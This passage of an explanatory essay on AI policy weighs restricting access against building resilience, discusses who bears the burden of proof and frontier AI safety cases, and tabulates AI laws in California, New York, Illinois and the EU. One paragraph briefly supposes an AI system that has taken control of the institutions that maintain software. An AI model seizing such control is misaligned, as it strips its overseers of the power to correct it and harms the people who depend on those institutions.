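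The two approaches can also support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time, and that testing before release could give defenders a head start. A delay of a few months is worthwhile only if people use it to remove some of the risk, as the delay calculation shows. Unless hospitals spend the time fixing their software, for example, the restriction only postpones an attack on them.

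The choice between these policies doesn't depend on whether AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous if AI is abnormal and adversaries are speeding up.

Resilience would fail if harm came faster than people could respond. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days would reach 100 million cases in two months if nothing slowed it, and no country could design, test and distribute a vaccine in that time. Screening DNA orders would still help because it happens before the outbreak, but a recovery plan would come too late for many people. AI in general would pose the same problem if it improved itself as rapidly as the AI Futures Project forecasts, since new abilities could arrive faster than schools and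 hospitals could prepare for them.

Relying on repair would also fail if nobody were left to do it, or if those who were left had no power to. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson is mainly about people who misuse AI. Better hospital software would do little against an AI system that had already taken control of the institutions that maintain that software. People have to act before that kind of harm occurs, by restricting what a system can do or by making sure it is safe.

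Even where resilience would work, it needs a government that can organize it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not known for passing the necessary laws, funding the work or coordinating many agencies. They think this is one reason people find restrictions tempting, since a president can impose some of them alone.

### Who has to show what

When nobody can prove that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, the side with the burden of proof loses. A developer who must prove complete safety can never release anything, and a regulator who must prove danger may have to wait for a disaster. So it matters how much proof is required, as well as who must provide it.

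It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) discusses fossil fuel companies and the people who live with their pollution. The companies earn money by acting early, while their neighbors may want more certainty about their water first. Similarly, an AI company earns the revenue from an early release, but strangers may suffer much of the harm. The company also knows the most about its model, which is another reason to ask it for evidence.

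One way to be cautious about unfamiliar capabilities is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that reviewers treat the system as unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it isn't. Safety cases became common in industries such as energy and transportation after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt that following a list of design rules was enough.

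Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which a developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. The argument allows for about a year of expected improvements, after which the developer must write a new one. In this example, unacceptable risk means at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

That standard is very demanding. If the chance of a flawed argument added one in 100,000 to the yearly risk, as in the collider example, that addition alone would be 100 times the limit. A regulator who insisted on such a number might get an overconfident report instead of a safer model. Critics complain that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence of how well safety cases work.

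The main laws on advanced AI ask for less than this.

| Law | When it applies | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report such incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year |
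| The EU's AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents |

None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. In California, a company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for not following it. The law also covers harms much smaller than a catastrophe from which society can't recover. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

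The European Union comes closer to shifting the burden of proof. It presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a developer who disagrees has to argue that the model is an exception. For some uses, such as sorting job applications, companies will have to show that a system meets the AI Act's requirements before they sell it, though the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027.
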